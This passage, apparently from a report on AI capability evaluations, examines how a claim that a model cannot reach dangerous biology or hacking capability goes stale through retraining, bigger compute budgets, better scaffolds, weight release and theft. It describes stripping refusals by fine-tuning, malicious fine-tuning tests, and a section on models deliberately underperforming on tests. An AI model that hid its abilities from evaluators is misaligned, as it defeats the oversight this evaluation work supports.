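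A model that learns from all its inputs would also learn from the tests, which makes frequent testing a problem. The evaluator can mostly avoid this by testing a frozen copy and deleting it afterwards, so the questions never reach the live model. But the bound still has to allow for what the live model might learn before the results come in.

### What each training event does to the 12% attestation

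The tasks in the table below concern biological weapons. The testers used a version of the model without refusals, but didn't fine-tune it on biology or any other subject.

| Training event | Effect on the inability claim |
|---|---|
| A fine-tune that only removes refusals | Stands, but any claim about safeguards is void |
| Light training for style or another language | Stands if general and biology benchmarks show no rise |
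| Substantial training on biology or laboratory work | Void until a re-test |
| A new base model under the old name | Void until a re-test |
| Long reinforcement learning on other subjects, such as software | Uncertain, so flagged until somebody checks |
| Fine-tuning access for customers | Limited to the original model, for people who can't retrain it |
| Learning during use | Limited to the tested snapshot |

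An evaluator who sorts training events this way will make mistakes. It is better to err toward re-testing, for the same reason that supports the strict view, which is that a missed re-test does more harm than an unnecessary one. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) takes a similar approach to deciding which uses of computing power count as work on AI capabilities, favoring counting too much over counting too little.

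They also treat work that uses little computing power as negligible. This makes sense for slowing the progress of a whole industry but would be a mistake for attestations. Such a rule would ignore the $426 fine-tune, even though a similar job with the wrong data might be enough to invalidate an attestation.

The hardest row to judge is reinforcement learning on other subjects. Practice at long software projects might teach a model to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes, which would help with a long biology task. It might instead teach habits that are useful only in software.

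As a first check that takes little compute, an evaluator can give the model many attempts at each task. In experiments on mathematics, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that a base model's success over many attempts generally predicts how well it does after reinforcement learning. If the 12% model solves 110 of the 200 tasks at least once in 128 attempts, sharpening alone could raise its score well past 30%, so the evaluator should require a full re-test after any long round of reinforcement learning. If it solves only 35, sharpening alone is unlikely to raise its score that far.

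The check doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, since 128 guesses will almost certainly include the right answer. A low result is also weaker evidence than a high one, because reinforcement learning can sometimes add abilities that didn't appear in 128 attempts.

Direct measurements would be better evidence. Whenever evaluators re-test an updated model, they learn how much its score on the secret questions changed, and they could ask the developer what kind of training came in between. They could publish both facts without revealing any questions. A few dozen such pairs would show whether reinforcement learning on software tends to raise a biology score by two points or twenty.

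## How much tools, scaffolds and better elicitation add to an unchanged model

A model whose weights never change can still score higher in June than it did on 1 March. The weights fix how the model responds to a given input, but people choose the input, decide what to do with the output and set how long the process runs. They can improve all of these:

- A clearer prompt, or a few solved examples, shows the model what a good answer looks like.
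- Tools such as a search engine or a database of gene sequences supply facts and calculations that the model gets wrong by itself.
- A scaffold splits a long task into steps and sends the model back to fix its mistakes.
- A bigger computing budget lets the model continue when it would otherwise have run out of time.
- Testers can collect many attempts and submit only the best.
- Several copies of the model can share out the work or criticise each other's plans.

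Once someone has found a better prompt, anyone can copy it and use it at almost no extra cost, whereas longer runs and bigger teams add to the cost of every use.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The people who invent these methods test them on different benchmarks, which makes the results hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues, whose 2023 estimates came up in the discussion of safety margins, convert every improvement into one unit. The *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the method:

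compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well unaided.

One of their examples is a 2021 experiment with a small and a large version of GPT-3:

1. The researchers trained the large model to give correct answers to 7,500 maths word problems.
2. They had the small model attempt the same problems, and trained a "verifier" to predict which attempts were right.
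3. On new problems, the small model wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one the verifier rated highest.
4. The small model did better than the large one, which had no verifier.

The large model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the method helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute as before.

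Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would match the gain from each of fourteen techniques. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer | Changes the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
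| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on two others | 5 to 50 times as much | No |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | Up to 10 times | No |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times | No |
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual and maths questions, none on translation | No increase | Yes |

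Several of the fourteen change the weights, as in the last row, so the headline figure overstates what the review can establish about a frozen model. Davidson and colleagues also relied on published papers instead of running experiments, and researchers tend to choose benchmarks that favor their method. A high figure can also mean that extra training barely helps on a particular benchmark. When they recalculated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with newer models, the gain was smaller. For many agents they could give no figure, because a bare model can't attempt the tasks.

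The review is good evidence that a cheap technique can sometimes substitute for a much larger training run, but evaluators can't use it to work out how many points to add to a 2026 score.

### What bigger budgets add

Until recently, extra time rarely helped, because models lost track of long tasks or couldn't recover from mistakes. The UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, finds that this has changed in cybersecurity since about November 2025. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave models private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than usual. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens per attempt to 50 million, the most AISI allowed, let the models solve about another 8% of its tasks. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so an attacker could afford one too.

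The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a similar pattern in longer attacks, including one with 32 steps against a purpose-built corporate network. Across seven models, it found no budget at which performance levelled off.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested larger budgets in other fields. It ran six frontier models with the same simple scaffold and compared their performance at each benchmark's usual budget and at a larger one.

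| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
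| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks were already large, so the small gains on them don't mean that software tasks need little computing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who tested with 1 million tokens would therefore have missed much more of the model's capability than one who tested with 16 million.

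On HealthBench, by contrast, models stopped improving within the small compute budget normally used. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Extra compute may or may not help on a secret biology test, because a model can check a gene sequence with software but can't check a laboratory protocol without a laboratory.

The McFadyen figures are generous in that the model could submit up to 999 answers to each task, and a single correct one counted as success. In half of these runs, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the bigger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The higher figure is the relevant one for hackers, who can usually see whether a break-in worked. The FrontierMath result is very uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems.

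Newer models make better use of extra compute. On AISI's hacking tasks, one recent model with 2.5 million tokens had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human expert about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same success rate on tasks that take about 4 hours. A token budget that was ample for last year's model may therefore stop this year's too early. This matters most for long tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. If the tasks in the 12% test would take an expert several days, failure at 2 million tokens is only weak evidence that the model couldn't do them with more.

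Some tests have found no such effect. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports negligible gains for one model on a hacking benchmark, though its experiments used limits of only 2.5 and 5 million tokens.

METR (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.5's token budget on its software tasks from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed. Evaluators have to measure the gain from a bigger budget for the model and kind of task in question, rather than assume a standard one.

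### What better scaffolds add

Scaffolds made a large difference to older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists software-task scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranging from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is only 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that spread is the difference between the two models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised average success on a software benchmark by almost 40% over a minimal scaffold, but that the gap has since shrunk. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or whether the benchmark has become too easy to show the difference.

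Two measurements of Claude Opus 4.5 show that the gain from a scaffold depends on the comparison. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the model scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. METR ran the same model on its own tasks and found that Claude Code was no better than a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. OpenAI's Codex didn't improve GPT-5's results either. METR suggests that these products work best with a person checking in. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended its run by offering further help when there was no user to respond.

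Switching scaffolds can also improve one model and make another worse. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found this on one benchmark when they compared 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs each model with several scaffolds. After allowing for cost and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model did. Claude Opus carried out the analysis under the researchers' guidance, and they call it a first pass.

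A model's abilities can change even when its score does not. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a different scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without making it better overall. Suppose the model in the 12% example solves 24 of the 200 tasks with one scaffold and 26 with another, but it solves only 10 tasks with both. The score rises by one percentage point, while someone who can try both scaffolds and recognise a correct result can get 40 tasks solved, or 20%.

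### From 12% towards 30%

Suppose the 12% test allowed 2 million tokens per task. In the earlier example of agreeing on changes in advance, the evaluator also tried four times the budget, and the model solved 34 tasks instead of 24. Two doublings therefore added 5 points. If each further doubling adds another 2.5 points, as the pattern in AISI's hacking tasks would suggest, the score approaches the danger threshold like this:

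| Tokens per task | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 12% | Measured |
| 8 million | 17% | Measured |
| 32 million | 22% | Projected |
| 128 million | 27% | Projected |
| About 300 million | 30% | Projected |

AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens each cost less than $60. If the cost rises in proportion, a run of 300 million tokens, 150 times the original budget, should cost less than $360.

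The projection could easily be wrong, because it extends a line far beyond the two measurements it is based on. If the tasks behave like HealthBench, the score will level off well short of 30%. The score could also rise faster than projected. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, a gain of over 5 points per doubling. At that rate, the 12% model would reach the threshold at about 20 million tokens.

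The evaluator can get a first warning that the score was still climbing when the test ended by checking the original logs for how many tasks the model had solved halfway through the token budget. Suppose it had solved 19 tasks by 1 million tokens and 24 by 2 million. McFadyen and colleagues convert the gain from the last doubling into points per tenfold increase in budget, and treat anything below 1 as weak remaining growth. Here the gain is 2.5 points, and 2.5 ÷ log₁₀(2) is about 8, well above that threshold.

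### Expired or mistaken?

Suppose that in June a second team scores 20% with the same model, tools and budget by writing a scaffold that makes the model check its work. In July the developer adds a scientific database, and the score rises to 28%. These two increases have different implications for the March attestation.

The attestation needs a *correction* if someone with access to the system on 1 March could have got the higher score then. The second team's scaffold would have worked just as well in March, so the attestation was too low from the start. Nobody could have used the database on that date, so in that case the attestation has *expired* as a claim about the new system.

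| Event | Possible on 1 March? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a tool | No | Expiry |
| Testers find a better prompt | Yes | Correction |
| The developer raises the budget customers may use | No | Expiry |
| Testers discover that customers could always use ten times the tested budget | Yes | Correction |
| An outsider's scaffold gets help from a newer model | No | Expiry |
| An outsider's scaffold uses only what existed in March | Yes | Correction, if the claim covered outside scaffolds |

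The last row depends on what the attestation claimed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing several scaffolds if the conclusion is about the model, and treating the scaffold as part of the system if the conclusion is about the two together. If an outsider builds a better scaffold, an attestation about the product as the developer ships it can still hold, but one about what anybody can do with the model must account for the new scaffold.

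After an attestation expires, the evaluator only has to test the system as it now stands, with the database. Attestations for other models are unaffected unless their developers add something similar.

A correction also applies from 1 March. Customers and insurers may have relied on the 12% for three months, and the evaluator should tell them the correct figure. A correction doesn't always void the attestation. At 20% the model is still below the danger threshold, but the margin has shrunk from 18 points to 10, so the attestation may have to expire sooner.

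The evaluator must then review its other attestations. If it used the same 40-hour method on fifteen models, all fifteen scores may be too low. It can't correct them by adding 8 points to each, because the same scaffold can help one model and hurt another. It should flag all fifteen attestations and re-test the models, starting with those that scored close to the threshold and with newer models, which tend to gain more from extra compute.

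Evaluators have a reason to present a correction as a routine expiry, since corrections are embarrassing. If the evaluator in the example announced only that the March attestation had expired, readers of the other fourteen attestations would never learn that the method was flawed.

### How hard testers have to try

In the EU code, Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets a minimum standard for elicitation. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques, such as adjusting the computing budget, scaffold, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model. They must also match two things:

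- the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under assessment
- the way people are expected to use the model, including the tools and scaffolds in any product the developer is planning, or that others already build around similar models

The first requirement prevents some corrections, because testers who try as hard as a real attacker are less likely to miss what an attacker would find. The second prevents some expiries. If the developer already planned in March to add the database, the testers should have included it. Appendix 3.4 adds that testers need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score.

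The code has no method for assessing the attackers' skill. Public scaffolds are a reasonable starting point, but private ones can leak. Gundlach and colleagues note that Claude Code's scaffolding leaked by accident in March.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It treats elicitation as an experiment and recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets. Testers explore with two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. If they tuned and scored on the same tasks, they might overstate the model's general ability by using a prompt that suits those particular questions.

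For the 200 secret tasks, this might mean 4 for exploring, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score. A score from only 50 tasks is less precise. If the model scores 12%, its true success rate could be about 9 points higher because of chance alone, compared with 4.5 points higher if all 200 tasks were scored. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with few tasks might do better to write new ones for tuning.

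When the claim is that a model cannot do something, overstating its ability is also the safer mistake. The split is meant to stop testers from tuning a prompt to one target, but an attacker who cares about that target can spend weeks doing so. An evaluator concerned about misuse could therefore publish both the final score, as the best estimate of general ability, and the best tuned score, as a cautious upper figure.

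The network also asks testers to record the settings they tried and discarded, which makes corrections easier to judge. If somebody publishes a promising new prompt in June, but the testers recorded in March that they had tried something very similar without success, the evaluator has less reason to doubt the 12%. The guidance formally excludes tests of agents, which include many dangerous-capability tests, but the network says its practices apply to many agent tests.

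#### Abilities a model hides

Better prompts and longer runs may not help if a model deliberately underperforms (*sandbagging*). AISI's December 2025 trends report found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but found no evidence yet of them doing it spontaneously. Appendix 3.2 requires developers to minimise the risk.

Researchers study hidden skills by training a model to hide one and then trying to recover it, for instance by fine-tuning the model on a small number of correct answers. If the skill returns after very little training, the model probably already had it. After a lot of training, it is hard to tell whether the training recovered an old skill or taught a new one. A method that works on a model researchers trained to hide a skill also may not work on a model that learned to do so by itself.

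If a hidden skill is recovered, the attestation should be corrected, because the model already had the skill on 1 March. The recovery would also cast doubt on the evaluator's attestations for closely related models, even those with very low scores, since sandbagging produces low scores.

### If elicitation always improves

If testers keep finding better methods, every attestation will eventually be found to have understated its model's capabilities. A sceptic could conclude that all attestations are void from the start.

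This is a good argument against claiming that a model cannot do something under any circumstances, but not against a claim limited to a stated amount of effort. The evaluator could attest that people who spend up to 32 million tokens per task, use methods that were public on 1 March and don't fine-tune the model will not get it past 30%. If another team later reaches 35% with a billion tokens per task, the claim still holds. If the team reaches 35% with 10 million tokens per task and a prompt that was public in February, the claim was wrong.

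METR (2026) reviews several ways to report ability as a function of spending, and two of them suit this purpose. The first is the lowest cost at which a model reaches a chosen score, such as 30% in the example. The second is the average cost of one success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success. If an attempt costs $10 and 2% of attempts succeed, a success costs $500 on average. An attacker who needs only one success, and can recognize it, may find $500 cheap even if the 2% success rate looks reassuring.

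The limit must be high enough that real attackers are unlikely to exceed it. A claim that covers only people who spend ten minutes and $5 would be easy to defend but useless. A dollar limit also weakens as computing gets cheaper, so the attestation should state the limit in tokens as well.

Human effort is harder to limit than computing. A team might need six months to invent a good scaffold, but once it is published, everyone else can get it in an afternoon. The claim about methods public on 1 March would still be true, but it would no longer describe what an attacker can do. For a reader concerned about attackers, publication has the same effect as a new tool, and the evaluator should rerun the 200 tasks with the published scaffold.

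Limits of this kind work less well for harm that an AI system might cause on its own, because there is no attacker whose budget the evaluator can estimate. The evaluator could instead limit the claim by how much computing power the system can obtain, but that helps only if the developer controls the computers the model runs on.

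## Whether an attestation can survive the release of model weights

A developer can limit tools, computing budgets and retraining only while it runs the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can ignore those limits. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe what changes:

- Users can switch off the filters around the model and train away the refusals inside it. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open models for this purpose.
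- Users can also add abilities, by training the model on new material, connecting it to tools or merging it with another model.
- The developer can't see who uses the model or what for.
- The developer can't take the model back. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

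There is also no time limit on modifying released weights. Someone who downloads them in 2026 can retrain them in 2029 with the methods, data and chips available then.

Releasing the weights helps readers of an attestation in one way, because any competent lab can then test the model, which makes a mistaken inability claim more likely to be discovered. By then, though, other people already have copies of the model.

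### Two positions on release

One position is that releasing a model's weights ends any attestation an evaluator made for the hosted model. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that evaluators test one model, while the public uses its *derivatives*, the versions other people make by fine-tuning it, compressing it, merging it or building it into an agent. Nobody has to test a derivative before using it, and people make new derivatives from existing ones, so the models in use differ more from the tested one with each generation.

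Their main evidence is that safety training can be removed cheaply. In one experiment they cite, researchers removed it from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200. But like the $50 fine-tuning jobs described earlier, removing safety training mainly makes a model more willing to help, so it doesn't weaken a claim of inability if the testers used a version that doesn't refuse requests. Fine-tuning has also raised some scores by 20 points or more, which is stronger evidence against the attestation.

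The other position is that the attestation can survive if the evaluator first builds and tests the most dangerous version that a capable adversary could make. If the evaluator does this well, no derivative should be more dangerous than the one it tested. The two sides partly agree, because Toh and Jain also regard adversarial fine-tuning as the test that matters for an open release. However, they would still keep the most capable models off the internet whatever the result.

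### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The main example of such a test comes from OpenAI. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could, a process that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls "malicious fine-tuning". The paper assumes an adversary with machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

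That is a generous budget for this model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour.

The work had three parts:

1. To remove refusals, they ran an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost nothing and did about as well as before on general benchmarks.
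2. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist datasets. They built one of these by having another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges, with a command line and a browser that blocked sites containing the solutions.

They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from dangerous in that area and thought fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

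#### What they found

The baseline was o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" danger level. The retrained biology model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at debugging protocols. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1.

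The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the model couldn't break into any of five simulated networks unaided. More attempts would help, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the challenges would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses could make that many, while one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

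OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach the High level, and the company released the models.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. An evaluator could have measured much of that without specialist training, which is mildly encouraging for those who don't have millions to spend on a test. The result has gaps, many of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their specialist datasets were small and their scaffolds simple. They didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. They also worked on a near-final version of the model, though they report that the final one had similar abilities.

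Part of the case for release was that other open models were already about as good at biology. That is a claim about the extra danger the release creates, and it can't replace an inability claim. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach the High level.

### What the outside reviewers criticised

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22, including six urgent ones, and thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six.

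METR's main remaining complaint was that nobody outside OpenAI could tell what score would have counted as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. In the 12% example, this would be like signing the attestation without disclosing the 30% threshold. A reader can't judge the margin without the threshold, and disclosing it would give an attacker very little help, though there are good reasons to keep test questions secret.

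The review was also narrow. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved METR's public statement. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

The most important limit was that METR was not asked about people who might modify the model with more resources than OpenAI's imagined adversary. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

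Counting only an attacker's own spending leaves a serious gap, because spending on derivatives adds up. Suppose an evaluator has shown that $2 million of retraining can't make a model dangerous. A start-up then spends $20 million on making the model better at laboratory work and publishes the result. An attacker with $500 can now start from a model that has already received ten times the tested budget. A budget limit in an attestation should therefore cover everything that anyone has spent on a derivative since the original release.

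Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. Some tests of hosted models provide part of the same evidence. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testers had access to a version of the model without its biological safeguards. Testing such a version shows what an attacker would gain by removing the safeguards, but not what the model could do after further training in biology.

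### Can a model resist retraining?

An attestation would be more likely to survive release if a developer could make the model hard to retrain for harm. Most attempts to do this add a defence after the main training run. Casper and colleagues report that even the best of these defences hold for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning (updates to the weights) when people other than their inventors attack them.

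Newer work has done little to change this. The title of *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) states its finding, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) concerns how such defences weaken as training continues. In November, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found that a defence called BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Under the strongest attacks, two older defences had similar scores for harmful behaviour.

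#### Leaving out the dangerous material

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a keyword list to find training documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document the list caught, about 8% of the main training data. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tried to teach them the missing biology.

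The filtered models still resisted fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. The filtering did not visibly harm the models' other abilities.

However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker could continue for a few thousand more steps at little extra cost. They think getting good training data may be a bigger obstacle, since the harmless substitute they used came from a project that cost over $200,000. Their models were small, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous biology.

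The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt. None of the defences tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied relevant text. The model in the 12% example has a web browser, so it could look up much of what a filter had removed.

#### An $80 attack

A newer result is less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how those proteins behave. But fine-tuning on the missing virus families restored the lost performance, and the computing cost about $80 even for the largest model.

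Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* similarly reports that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered biological models and that common techniques can recover it. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing weights. That justification now looks weak for protein models.

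The attackers had relevant data in both experiments, so the different results may come from the different kinds of model. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and used roughly half as much data from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut in the same way. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a filter will work in one model because it worked in another. It has to try to undo the filter's effect, and it can attest only that the filter withstood a stated amount of effort.

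### Why a worst-case result still ages

Even an excellent worst-case test covers only what adversaries could do when it was run. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to write some of their biology training data, and somebody repeating the exercise today could use a much stronger model. They could also use better scaffolds and reinforcement learning methods, and the same money might buy more computing. All of these would make the old weights more capable, and those weights remain available to anyone who kept a copy.

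However, an error in the attestation matters less once a more dangerous model is available for free. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models lag 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, so stronger ones soon replace the best open models. An attacker then has less reason to spend money on the old model, though the claim that it lacks a capability can still become false. The attestation matters most while the model is among the best that people can download.

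Suppose the developer in the 12% example wants to release the weights on 1 June. In May the evaluator spends $2 million building the most dangerous version it can, and that version solves 36 of the 200 tasks, or 18%. Because of sampling error, its true success rate could plausibly be about 5 points higher, which would put it just under 7 points below the 30% threshold. If outsiders can add 2 points a month, the invented rate used earlier, they would reach the threshold in a little over three months, so the attestation could run until 1 September.

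On 2 September, however, the weights will still be on people's computers. To support the claim for a full year at the same rate, the evaluator would have to set aside 24 of the 30 points for growth. The remaining 6 must cover the score and sampling error, so the worst version could solve no more than about 5 of the 200 tasks. Outsiders may improve a model more slowly than its developer would, but a margin that is ample for a hosted model can be far too small for an open one.

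### Testing has to come first

When an attestation for a hosted model fails, the developer can restrict the model, repair it or withdraw it. During SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, an early variant with its outer filters disabled rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, and before the public release on 17 November, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request. If OpenAI had already published the weights, it could have offered a repaired version, but nobody with the old one would have had to switch.

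Revoking the attestation for a released model still warns insurers and businesses, and it may persuade websites to stop hosting the files. But it can't remove existing copies, and the people most likely to misuse the model are especially unlikely to delete theirs. So the evaluator should finish the worst-case test before release. If there isn't enough time or money to do the test properly, the evaluator shouldn't sign an attestation about the open model.

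Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing a model in stages. A developer could first offer it through a hosted service, then let customers fine-tune it there, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. The evaluator would learn how much capability real users can add while the developer can still stop them. A trial without incident is only weak evidence of safety, though, because an attacker who knows that the weights are coming can wait until they are published.

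### Theft and leaks

An attestation for a hosted model assumes that only the developer has the weights. If someone steals them and posts them online, the effect is the same as that of a planned release, except that probably nobody has run a worst-case test.

If the thieves keep the weights to themselves, fewer people can modify the model, but those people may be unusually capable. A group that can break into a leading AI company may well have more than the few million dollars that Wallace and colleagues assumed. It might also steal an internal version that the developer had already trained not to refuse, which would let it skip the first step of malicious fine-tuning.

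If the weights are stolen, the attestation can remain in force for customers of the hosted service, but it is void for anyone with a stolen copy unless the evaluator has tested against an adversary of that strength. Since outsiders can't see a theft, the developer has to tell the evaluator as soon as it suspects one. If a model is an obvious target, an evaluator could run the worst-case test even when the developer doesn't plan to release the weights, so that readers would have some evidence if they were stolen.

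### What happens to the 12% attestation

The table below assumes that the developer releases the weights on 1 June, after the $2 million test in May.

| Claim | After release |
|---|---|
| The tested version scored 12% on 1 March | Stands |
| Customers can't get the developer's hosted service past 30% | Continues until its end date, for the hosted service only |
| Filters and refusals will prevent misuse | Void for downloaded copies, and flagged for the hosted service |
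| Nobody can ever get the model past 30% | Void |
| Nobody can get it past 30% with $2 million of retraining and the methods available in May | Continues until 1 September |
| The same claim about a derivative that has already had $20 million of retraining | Void until somebody tests that derivative |

The claim about the hosted service's safeguards needs a flag once the weights are released, because attackers can practise on a downloaded copy and then try successful attacks on the hosted service.

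If the evaluator had skipped the May test, the attestation would support no claim about what people can do with the downloaded weights, because the March testers did not fine-tune the model and anyone can fine-tune it after 1 June.

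## Whether changes can be noticed and re-testing can keep up

Suppose the developer in the 12% example retrains the model on 10 April and keeps the old name. The attestation from 1 March is now void, but readers will rely on it until somebody notices the change. Somebody then needs several weeks to run the test again. The live certificates that Brundage and colleagues propose, with their periodic, event-triggered and continuous reviews, depend on people noticing changes and having time to re-test. An end date depends only on having time to re-test, because it passes whether or not anyone notices a change.

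### What an outsider can see

The first clue to whether a model might change is its name. *Version Drift*, an essay on keeping evaluations current, describes how the main providers name their versions. OpenAI offers dated snapshots, Anthropic offers pinned identifiers, and Google's "latest" names for its Gemini models point to a new release as soon as there is one. A dated version should keep the same weights, but a customer who asks for "latest" can get a different model overnight without changing anything.

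A dated model name covers only the weights, so the provider can still change the system prompt, safety filters, tools or the documents the model searches without changing the name. Published change notes disclose some of these changes, but the developer decides what to include. An evaluator can't tell from a note about "improved reasoning" whether the new training data included virology.

Outsiders can also send the same prompt again and again and look for a difference. Comparing the answers takes many queries, because models vary their wording. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use a cheaper signal. Some providers return the model's log probabilities, which show how likely it considered each possible next token. The method has four steps:

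1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the log probabilities of the leading candidates.
2. Repeat this several times, because the numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed.
3. Do the same later, and measure how far the average for each token has moved.
4. Shuffle the two sets of results together many times. If random splits rarely produce a gap as large as the real one, something has probably changed.

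On small open models, this method detected changes as slight as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a model) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Most were at companies that host open models. The provider with the highest rate averaged 2.2 changes a year per endpoint, few enough for an evaluator to investigate each one.

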